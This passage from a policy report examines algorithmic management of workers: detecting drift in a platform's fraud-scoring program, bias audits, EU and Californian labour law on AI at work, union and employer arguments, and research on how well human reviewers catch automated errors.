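In this example, b is the number of cases that changed toward suspension and c the number that changed away from it.

| | Unchanged program, run twice | Before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Changed toward suspension (b) | 11 | 40 |
| Changed away from suspension (c) | 9 | 10 |
| Same answer | 980 | 950 |
| McNemar's statistic | (11 − 9)²/20 = 0.2 | (40 − 10)²/50 = 18 |

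If the changes were only noise, they would be equally likely to go in either direction. The statistic would then be 0.2 or more about two times in three, so the first result is unremarkable. It would exceed 3.84, a common cutoff for an alarm, only one time in 20. It would reach 18 or more about once in 45,000 times, so the update has almost certainly made the program harsher on cases like these.

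Comparing totals would have missed this. If the old version suspends 300 of the 1,000 couriers and the new one suspends 330, a test that treats the results as coming from two separate groups of people gives a statistic of about 2.1, well below the 3.84 threshold. That test allows for the second group containing more suspicious couriers by chance, which is impossible here because both versions judged the same 1,000 records. Kübler and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks for language models, where developers usually compare overall accuracy and so overlook small but real declines.

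When only a few answers change, staff can directly calculate the probability that noise alone would produce the pattern. If five cases change, all toward suspension, that probability is ½⁵, or 1 in 32.

McNemar's test measures whether changes lean in one direction, not how many there are. If the update had moved 25 cases toward suspension and 25 away, the statistic would be zero. Changes that cancel out don't matter to Kübler and colleagues, who want to know whether a model has become less accurate, but 25 couriers would still lose their accounts. The platform should also compare the number of changes with the number it gets from rerunning the unchanged program. If ten reruns never altered more than 28 answers, 50 changes after the update would be suspicious even if they were evenly split.

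The test doesn't show whether the new answers are worse, since an update might have made the program better at spotting cheats. But it gives staff a list of 40 records to read. If most of them have gaps in their location traces, staff would find the fault in version 8 fairly easily before the program suspended anybody.

### Who receives the alarm

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can pause the program and has time to investigate. That person should get the panel cases whose answers changed, the matched couriers whom the program treated differently, and the dates of any changes to the software, the threshold or the app. If answers to the panel cases have changed by more than the usual noise, the system itself has changed. If they are stable while live suspensions rise, the cause is more likely the couriers, the customers, the incoming data or chance.

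The team that runs the program may prefer not to find inconsistencies, because every alarm means extra work and perhaps back pay. The simplest way to get fewer alarms is to widen the limits that trigger them. A company can make this harder by setting the limits in advance, recording every change to them and sending the alarms to somebody outside the team as well.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

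The best-known law on testing hiring software, New York City's Local Law 144, requires a different kind of check. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law's requirement that employers commission an independent bias audit before they use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 36/40, or 0.9. An audit is valid for one year, and the employer must publish a summary.

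Suppose the supplier updates the tool in March, and it now selects 20% of men and 18% of women. The ratio is still 0.9, although half of the people who would have passed in February now fail. Consistency monitoring would detect this change. But a tool that disadvantaged women to the same degree every month might never trigger a drift alarm, while the yearly audit would reveal the low ratio.

Even within one month, equal rates between groups don't guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Zemel and colleagues describe an employer that deliberately interviews unqualified members of a protected group, expecting them to fail. Its interview rates are equal between groups, but qualified members of the protected group still don't get jobs.

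Group audits do have a practical advantage. Gupta and colleagues explain that a monitor for group differences can discard individual decisions and keep only a few running totals, while a monitor for individual fairness has to store every decision. Monitoring individual fairness therefore means keeping far more of the couriers' location data.

Facchini criticises the New York audit for assuming that a system stays much the same for a year. Suppliers of language models decide when to change or retire them, with zero to six months' notice. The one model in the study that was still on sale under its old name behaved measurably differently a year later. Facchini wants a change of model to trigger a new audit, whatever the date, and suppliers to identify the exact version in every answer.

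Other researchers have proposed continuous auditing, in which the organisation that uses a system checks it almost in real time. Facchini objects that this gives the job to a company that neither controls the model nor sees when it changes. A reference panel partly solves this problem because it lets an employer detect changes that the supplier never announced, even if the employer can't reverse them.

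### The legal duties to monitor

The Platform Work Directive requires an evaluation at least every two years, which must cover working conditions and equal treatment where relevant. Ogletree Deakins, an American employment law firm, lists this evaluation among the ways the directive goes further than the AI Act. Platforms must send the results to workers' representatives and, on request, to individual workers and national authorities.

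The European Union did not prescribe a method. A platform could compare similar cases month by month and report the trend, or it could calculate averages for men and women from one recent month. Only the monthly comparison would be likely to reveal drift. The workers' representatives could ask for a reference panel, but the text doesn't let them insist on one.

The two-year interval could also delay the first results. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the expected start date for the key provisions of the draft Czech law. If the two years run from that day, a platform in Prague could put off its first evaluation until the end of 2028.

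Another part of the directive may have more effect on updates. Platforms must inform workers before introducing changes to their automated systems that affect working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. A platform can hardly do this without knowing what an update changes, so it has a reason to test each one first. For substantial changes, it must also inform and consult the workers' representatives. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country. With the panel's results from before and after an update, the expert could run McNemar's test in a few minutes.

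The AI Act requires something closer to continuous monitoring, but mainly from the companies that make high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. Under the post-market monitoring rules in Article 72, the maker must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale, including data from the organisations that use it. These duties start in December 2027 for employment systems.

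The maker can rerun a panel on every version but may never learn which couriers lost their accounts. The platform knows which couriers did, but often can't see when the model changes. Article 26 requires employers to monitor a system's operation on the basis of the maker's instructions and to report problems to the maker where relevant. If those instructions don't mention comparing similar cases, the article gives employers no clear duty to compare them.

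## What unions and employers would have instead

Under the safeguards described so far, the company runs the review, decides when to pause its program and sets the limits that trigger an alarm, while the courier can do little more than ask it to reconsider one decision. Neither unions nor employers' organisations would make individual appeals the main safeguard. Unions and many labour lawyers think the company has too much control, and they want workers' representatives to help decide what the software may do. Employers' organisations think the law already protects workers well enough and that more procedure would mostly add cost.

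### What one courier can't see

The courier from the tower block knows why the stops were long but not how the program treats other couriers, and the one suspension the courier knows of would fit almost any explanation. Suppose 1,000 of the invented platform's 20,000 couriers mainly serve tower blocks, and the program suspends 60 of them a month. That is 6%, compared with about 1.8% of the other couriers. Anyone who has the platform's totals can quickly calculate these rates and ask why they differ.

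A union could ask its members for their data, but it would get few cases. In a union of 500 couriers, about 25 would serve tower blocks, and the program would suspend one or two of them in a typical month. Collecting 18 cases would take about a year, and by then the platform may have replaced the program.

Adams-Prassl's Oxford blueprint of June 2026 would oblige an employer to tell workers' representatives directly which systems it uses, what data and weightings those systems rely on, and how far humans are involved. Representatives could request more information and get it within a month. They could also obtain machine-readable data about individual workers, with those workers' consent. Totals such as suspension rates would more likely come from a yearly impact assessment, which Adams-Prassl also wants to make compulsory. Representatives could then sue or complain to the data protection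 authority on behalf of a whole group. Spanish law already requires companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms that affect working conditions function.

Workers may also lack the time to contest a decision, or fear what will happen if they do. A letter from supporters of California's SB 7, published by the digital rights group EFF (2025), describes such workers. Drivers for Amazon Flex, the company's delivery app, reported losing their work because of road construction, traffic jams and locked apartment buildings. Nurses who find shifts through the apps ShiftKey and Clipboard reported losing their accounts for missing shifts when they were ill or their cars had broken down. If the workers' reports are accurate, the fault lies in a rule that counts every missed shift the same way. An appeal could excuse one nurse, but an agreement with the company could stop the program from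 counting absences for illness.

### Bargaining over the rules

In Social Europe, Aloisi and De Stefano point out that unions have long negotiated over pay, hours, tasks, targets and discipline. If an employer buys software in which someone else has already made these choices, those choices are no longer negotiated and start to look like technical necessities. Data protection law doesn't solve this, because a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set targets that nobody can reasonably meet.

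The fraud threshold is a choice of this kind. Suppose the invented platform raised it from 90 to 93.

| Each month | Threshold of 90 | Threshold of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest couriers suspended | 100 | 50 |
| Cheats suspended | 300 | 250 |
| Pay that honest couriers lose, at €1,000 each | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Extra meals stolen, at €15 a day per cheat | – | €22,500 |

The couriers would gain more than twice what the platform would lose. But the platform has little reason to make the change on its own, since it pays for the meals and not for the lost wages. An appeal wouldn't change the threshold either, because the reviewer only decides whether one courier cheated. A union could offer the platform something in return for the change, such as support for identity checks before each shift.

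Representatives' influence depends on the kind of right they hold. An employer that must consult them has to hear their views before it decides, but need not follow them. Bargaining aims at an agreement. German law goes further on some subjects, including technology that monitors performance, and requires management to agree its policy with the works council, which the staff elect.

The Platform Work Directive requires consultation but nothing stronger, and only for platform workers who count as employees. Representatives of self-employed couriers have some of the directive's rights to information but no right to consultation.

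Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to promote bargaining over the introduction, design and substantial modification of these systems, even while a collective agreement is in force. Representatives would have access to independent experts. Workplaces without a union would get joint committees or something similar, and a minimum set of legal rights would protect everybody. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, also argues that an employer's own risk assessment isn't enough. It praises a 2021 German law that lets works councils bring in outside technical experts when they need them.

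In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they already consult, but TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* points out that they mainly consulted other managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD.

The most direct test of consultation is an experiment that Milanez ran for the OECD, reported in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025). Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system whose adjustable settings affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the design and agreed on one that, in their view, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

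This shows that the two sides can find such a design when they look for one together. The result rests on the participants' judgement of a simulation, so the design may not perform as well on a real production line. German works councils also negotiate with strong legal rights, so the outcome could differ where management can ignore the other side. Milanez calls for further research with more participants, other sectors and other countries.

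Some support comes from outside the laboratory. TUAC cites evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm to workers who have substantial influence over company decisions. Adams-Prassl describes how BT, a British telecommunications company, worked with its repair staff to design a program that allocated their jobs. The program matched jobs to workers more accurately and cut costs, and workers kept a say in their schedules. Such examples matter because appeals seldom cover how software distributes tasks and shifts. None of this evidence measures whether bargaining reduces wrongful suspensions or dismissals.

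### Uses to ban outright

The union side wants some uses banned rather than subjected to better procedures. Adams-Prassl's blueprint would forbid employers to monitor workers off duty, in bathrooms or in conversations with their representatives. It would also forbid collecting data to manipulate workers' emotions or to predict whether they will exercise their legal rights, especially the right to organise. These bans would apply even if workers consented.

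A ban has the advantage that no worker has to prove a mistake. If employers are forbidden to predict who will join a union, the accuracy of the prediction doesn't matter. The EU's AI Act already prohibits most systems that infer workers' emotions, and its Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to infer union membership or predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights.

A ban on using AI to identify union organisers is hard to enforce because a program may pick them out even if nobody designed it to, for example by flagging couriers who exchange many messages and often meet at the same café. Outsiders would find this only by comparing the flagged couriers with the rest, so a ban works better if workers' representatives can also get the data.

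### The employers' case

Without the software, a human manager would make the decision, and managers also make mistakes. In the insurance company's noise audit, two underwriters who priced the same customer typically differed by 55%. If the platform's depot managers used to suspend 150 honest couriers a month on their own judgement, a union that persuaded the platform to switch off its program would cause 50 more honest couriers a month to lose their accounts. Managers in the OECD's survey reported that algorithmic management often improves the quality of their decisions. They were judging their own work, but it is fair to ask critics to compare software with the managers it replaces.

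Software is sometimes worse than a human manager. A manager's distrust of couriers at tower blocks affects one depot, but the same fault in a program affects every depot on the same day.

Employers also object to how much the word "algorithmic" covers. BDA, the central association of German employers, speaks for a million companies with 30.5 million workers. Its *AI at work* (2026) points out that companies have used software for decades to plan shifts, allocate tasks and check quality, often without any AI. BDA fears that a broad law would disrupt routines that nobody complains about.

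The California Hospital Association and its allies made a similar case when they asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 7. They argued that the bill covered simple scheduling software and security systems, even where these played only a tiny part in a decision, and that workers would get too many notices for them to be useful. The coalition wanted to limit notices to consequential decisions, such as discipline and dismissal, that involve little or no human judgement. State senator Steven Choi complained in *Veto Request* (2025) that the bill regulated even low-risk tools.

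They have a point about the notices, since a warehouse worker who has clicked through a dozen messages about the rota and door badges may well click through the one about the program that recommends dismissals. Adams-Prassl also warns against overloading individuals with information, which is one reason to send the full details to representatives who have time to read them.

BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work, from the GDPR to the directives on working time and equal treatment. It proposes bringing all the existing requirements together in one tool instead of adding new ones. BDA describes how the requirements overlap. For example, the AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system, while another directive already entitles employees to be informed and consulted about substantial changes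 to how work is organised. Both organisations reject the Platform Work Directive as a model for other sectors, and BusinessEurope calls it "over-prescriptive".

BDA also blames regulation for slow adoption. Only 37% of German companies use AI, and in a 2023 survey 85% named data protection as an obstacle. The survey covered AI in general, so it can't show how much a rule about dismissals would slow a company that wants a customer chatbot.

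Whether existing law is enough depends largely on where the worker lives. Suppose a supermarket employs its own delivery staff and dismisses one of them because of a false fraud score. In Germany, most employees in all but the smallest firms can challenge a dismissal in a labour court, where the employer has to justify it. In California, most employment is "at will". An employer can dismiss someone for a bad reason or none, unless the reason is illegal, such as race or union activity, and a mistaken score is not in itself an illegal reason.

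Discrimination law wouldn't help much in the broken lift case either, because people who deliver to tower blocks are not a protected group. If most of them belonged to one ethnic minority, they might have a claim of indirect discrimination, but they would need the platform's figures to prove it. Adams-Prassl notes that claimants often struggle with evidence and that discrimination law acts only after the harm.

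### How each side answers the other

Unions can answer the objection that negotiation takes too much time by pointing out that a company negotiates once per system but reviews every case. If ten people each spend 20 hours discussing an update, that takes 200 hours, the same as reviewing the 400 couriers whom the program flags in a single month at half an hour each. Employers can reply that a large company has far more than one system. Negotiating over 50 of them would take 10,000 hours, much of it spent on harmless tools. Both calculations support concentrating negotiation on the few systems that can cost people their income.

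Consultation can also delay repairs. If the platform had needed a month of talks before replacing the faulty version 8, couriers in basements would have kept losing their accounts. An agreement could avoid this by letting the platform immediately pause a program or return to an earlier version, and discuss the change afterwards.

Employers have more reason to worry about fraud when representatives receive the full formula than when a courier learns which order is in dispute. Adams-Prassl proposes publishing impact assessments without confidential technical details and giving the complete version only to representatives and regulators, under a duty of confidentiality. That would keep the formula from most cheats, but a platform with representatives at 50 depots would reasonably worry about leaks.

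Workers who try to get around an algorithm may not gain much in the long run. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), which draws on 37 interviews with managers at digital labour platforms, examines whether such resistance inadvertently strengthens the systems. This could happen if the company learns from each workaround which gap to close. A negotiated rule is harder for the company to tighten without anyone noticing.

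Employers can point to existing bans on retaliation. SB 947 forbids them to punish employees for using their rights under it or complaining to the state, and the Platform Work Directive helps dismissed workers by shifting the burden of proof. Unions can reply that software makes retaliation hard to see. If a platform sent 15% fewer orders to couriers who had complained, each courier would notice only a few quiet weeks. Someone comparing 40 of them with similar colleagues would be much more likely to spot the difference. A representative can also raise a problem without naming the worker who reported it.

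However, a union that answers to the majority could accept higher pay instead of better protection against fraud scores. In any month, the program wrongly suspends 100 of 20,000 couriers, and the other 19,900 might prefer the pay. SB 947 permits this trade because a collective agreement can waive the law. This is a strong reason for the minimum legal rights that Aloisi and De Stefano want alongside bargaining.

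BDA also favours collective agreements, and in *Only competitive companies can create quality jobs* (2026) it asks the EU to give them priority over new regulation. But it insists that negotiations remain voluntary, and BusinessEurope opposes any mandatory threshold for the share of workers covered by agreements. A well-organised works council at a car maker could do well under this approach, but couriers without a union would have nobody to negotiate for them and no new law to protect them.

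### What California's employers won

Employers shaped SB 7 before it reached the governor. Amendments in the State Assembly removed its restrictions on software vendors and reduced what notices had to include, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The bill also lost a worker's right to correct the data a system uses.

Newsom vetoed what remained of the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared the bill author's concern that unregulated systems could harm workers, but he criticised the notices and objected that the bill "fails to directly address incidents of misuse", as HR Dive reports. He also thought that the state's forthcoming privacy rules "partially covered" some uses. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he didn't say which. The overlap is partial, since a business can avoid those rules by having a qualified person analyse the output. The state's chamber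 of commerce, CalChamber (2025), thanked him for listening to the coalition against the bill's "sweeping approach".

The successor, SB 947, ended up close to what the hospital coalition had asked for in 2025. It requires notices only for discipline and dismissal, and only if the employer relied primarily on the software. After a committee vote on 30 June 2026, the California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* still described notices about "employment-related decisions" in general and an independent investigation to corroborate those decisions. The final text dropped the broader notices and the investigation, along with workers' right to sue and the protection of platform workers.

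In an August letter, BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the removal of the right to sue. It continued to object to the bill's breadth and its overlap with other rules. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, also opposed the bill. Employers narrowed the bill, but Newsom still signed it.

Worker advocates mainly criticize the law's enforcement. One criticism, in a National Law Review article, is that employees can't claim lost wages or compensation for emotional distress under the law. An employee who earns $800 a week and needs ten weeks to find another job after a dismissal that nobody corroborated would lose $8,000. The civil penalty is $500, and most of it goes to the state if the employee recovers it by suing on the state's behalf. Punitive damages and the employee's legal fees could still make the case expensive for the employer.

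A bill in the US Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers sue for their actual losses or for statutory damages of up to $20,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. According to the article, the bill is unlikely to advance. Employers can reasonably object to sums of this size, because a company that sent 100 defective notices could face claims for $2 million even if every dismissal was justified. A law that limited workers to their actual losses would avoid this problem, and the dismissed employee would still receive $8,000.

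### The Quality Jobs Act

The same dispute is now under way in Brussels, where the European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act for ordinary employees as well as platform workers. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the GDPR and the AI Act form the general framework, but the Platform Work Directive's additional safeguards protect only people who work for platforms, a gap the new Act could fill.

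The European Parliament has asked for a law on algorithmic management, and industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reports that the request passed by a large majority. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission said that it was committed to responding with a legislative act, subject to the results of its consultations, and that EU action should also help companies take up AI.

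Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first phase of the consultations, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) wants a separate directive on AI at work. It would give representatives access to relevant data, require employers to involve unions in decisions to introduce AI, and let workers challenge and overturn AI decisions. BusinessEurope doubts that one act should cover so many subjects and warns that new requirements would undo the simplification the Commission has promised.

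In July 2026 the Commission opened a second phase, which ran until 28 September. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reports that the measures under study would require automated decisions to be transparent and under human supervision, and would not allow them to lead to excessive surveillance. These measures are closer to the Platform Work Directive than to ETUC's demands, since none includes a right to negotiate over a system's design.

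In August, the Commission had not decided whether to include an explicit right to contest algorithmic decisions, according to Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii*. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) explains that it was also still unclear whether the package would be one directive or several. A separate directive on algorithmic management could pass or fail on its own, while a single directive would let governments trade the rules on algorithmic management against others, such as those on subcontracting.

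Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president in charge of the act, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* reports that the Commission was still preparing to present it at the start of that month. Even a strong proposal would take years to reach workers, because Parliament and the national governments must agree on a text, which each country then turns into law. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and most countries missed the deadline for national laws five years later. At the same pace, a supermarket's delivery staff could expect their new rights around the end of 2031.

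## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Both a right to appeal and a human decision before the penalty depend on a person noticing that the software is wrong. The invented platform's reviewer has so far recognised 60 of every 100 honest couriers, but real reviewers may not do as well. Across studies of people checking a machine's work, the share of its mistakes they corrected ranged from about a fifth to almost nine-tenths.

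*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they may act on its wrong advice. Someone who reviews suspensions mainly risks following wrong advice, since the program has already flagged every courier under review. The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is to reject correct advice. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

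### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Green (2021), a public policy researcher, surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. Green argued that the policies also do harm by giving officials a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. Green wanted agencies to justify each algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get approval through a democratic public review.

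Green later made a similar point about banned Gmail accounts. The people reviewing those bans "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A platform that suspends 400 couriers a month could easily put its reviewers under the same pressure.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has since taken up much of this criticism. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes through common assumptions about oversight, such as that reviewers know what to do and have the authority to do it, and gives a real case where each one failed. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it decided alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

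In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects automation bias. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct estimate because of wrong advice. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts relied more on the AI.

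Reviewers also need evidence to check the answer against, and it has to be easy enough to read. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A reviewer who has only a fraud score and a courier's denial is worse off than these radiologists, who all had the image in front of them.

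Some reviewers notice a mistake but are afraid to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, unclear guidelines and local managers who, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or banned overrides. Reviewers at a delivery platform will probably hear about it if they reinstate a cheat, but not if they keep an honest courier suspended.

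Finally, people pay less attention when mistakes are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which participants made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) mentions an experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI. On the invented platform, one in four flagged couriers is honest, so a reviewer often sees mistakes. If engineers improved the program until only 4 of the 400 flagged couriers were honest, the reviewer would see one mistake in every 100 files. Far fewer honest couriers would need the review, but each of them might be less likely to get a careful one.

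### Experiments with job applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased AI. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

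Without AI advice, participants chose more white than non-white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations.

In some conditions, participants moved towards the advice even when they rated it as poor. This suggests that warning reviewers about automation bias may not be enough, though the EU's AI Act names the bias explicitly, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing. The test seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was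 statistically significant.

The four main candidates were equally qualified, so nobody made a worse hire by following the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily human reviewers follow a biased system than of how often they miss a clear error. It most resembles the platform's doubtful cases, where the evidence for and against a courier is about even and the score can decide the outcome.

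Professionals behaved differently in a 2023 experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had.

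Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Yet even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. The discriminatory system still influenced their choices, as participants using it favoured men while those without AI tended to favour women. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted guidance on when to override a system.

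People did not reliably separate good advice from bad in either experiment, although the two results seem contradictory. The online participants in the American experiment mostly followed both kinds. The professionals in the European experiment gave little weight to either, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the European results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

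### When people improve the result

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. They search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. For each vacancy, an AI suggests 100 candidates. Recruiters can look at the list or skip it, and either way they can search the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and compared the rates at which women and men were selected.

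| How candidates were selected | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, with no human involved | 70% |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 81% |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and also searched | 85% |

The recruiters may have improved on the AI because the portal hid names, photographs and gender, and because they could look beyond the AI's suggestions. The candidates they found through their own searches after viewing the AI's list were the most gender-balanced group, at 88%, compared with 79% for those they picked from the list. But recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on how hard the vacancy looked to fill, so part of the gap between 81% and 85% may reflect differences between vacancies. Gender balance also doesn't show whether recruiters contacted the best candidates.

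Results from medicine vary just as much. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The results probably differ because people checking dictation can compare the text with a recording or their memory of the conversation, while people checking a fluent draft have to go back to the patient's record to see what is wrong.

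Green also mentions an exception to the general pessimism. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-assessment tool's mistaken scores. They had the reports about the families as well as the scores.

Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy and 702 members of the public from nine countries to identify military targets. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to biased judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm more closely matched its reliability. The researchers credit the cadets' education but say they can't prove it, since cadets may differ from the public in other ways.

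In the most encouraging cases, the reviewers had a source of information besides the machine's answer. To check the decision about the courier from the tower block, the reviewer needs the customer's telephone number and enough time to call.

### What a careful review costs

A reviewer can read a courier's file in half an hour, but might need 45 minutes to telephone customers as well. Suppose a reviewer costs €40 an hour and recognises 60% of honest couriers in a 45-minute review, but 10% in a three-minute look at the screen. Suppose also that 70 couriers appeal each month, 20 of them honest.

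| Monthly review | Hours | Cost | Honest couriers cleared | Cost per honest courier cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes on each of 400 suspensions | 300 | €12,000 | 60 of 100 | €200 |
| 45 minutes on each of 70 appeals | 52.5 | €2,100 | 12 of 20 | €175 |
| 3 minutes on each of 400 suspensions | 20 | €800 | 10 of 100 | €80 |

A manager who looked only at the last column would choose the three-minute review, which leaves 90 honest couriers suspended. Using the careful review for all 400 cases instead would cost another €11,200 a month and save 50 more couriers a total of €50,000 in lost pay. But as with the fraud threshold, the platform would be paying for a benefit that goes to the couriers.

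At €1,000 per wrongful suspension, the careful review is worth its €12,000 cost if it clears at least 12 honest couriers. Reviewers also clear some cheats by mistake. If they clear 30 of the 300, and each steals a €15 meal a day for the next month, the platform loses another €13,500. The review then has to clear at least 26 honest couriers to be worthwhile. Reviewers who caught mistakes at the physicians' rate, a quarter to a third, would only just manage that.

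### Better conditions for reviewers

A platform can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, as the EDPS suggests for decisions that aren't urgent. The pathologists judged first and seldom gave up a correct estimate. This is encouraging, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so judging first may not be the reason. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did.

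Hiding the score is less useful if reviewers know that the program has flagged everyone in the pile. The platform could mix in files from couriers the program didn't flag, so that reviewers couldn't assume a file was suspicious. Reviewing 100 extra files a month at 45 minutes each would take another 75 hours.

Explaining a score can help reviewers or mislead them. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a program. When the program's advice was wrong but came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative, and proposes testing reviewers with and without explanations that link to the evidence. For example, "unusual stops" may sound like a convincing reason for a courier's score, but a link to the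 location trace would at least let the reviewer see that the stops were all at one address.

A second human reviewer could catch what the first one missed. If each recognises 60% of honest couriers and their mistakes are independent, there is an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) that at least one of them will recognise any given honest courier. Adding the second reviewer would double the hours to 600 a month. If the platform cleared everyone whom either reviewer believed, it would also clear 19% of cheats instead of 10%. The EDPS notes that two people can judge without seeing each other's answers, so that the second doesn't simply agree with the first. But their mistakes are still unlikely to be fully independent, because neither reviewer can learn about the broken lift from a file that doesn't mention it.

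### AI as a second reviewer

Using another AI as the second reviewer would be much cheaper. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Using several different systems therefore catches more errors than using one, but it would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

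All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness when language models checked clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy didn't fix it. The physicians in the study of patient messages caught omissions at about the same rate as other errors. An AI reviewer might notice that a location trace belongs to a different courier, but it may not notice that the record doesn't mention whether the building's lift was working.

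This is a reason to use AI in addition to ordinary human review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this combination for SNAP, the American food benefit programme. If the AI flags only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone brings 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of other cases raises that number to 25. The simulation assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, which is much better than the physicians managed.

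### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some in the decisions they review. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray are already tested this way. Their system, Threat Image Projection, inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they missed one. The EDPS recommends such tests for keeping people alert. The tests also provide the feedback that the European professionals said they lacked.

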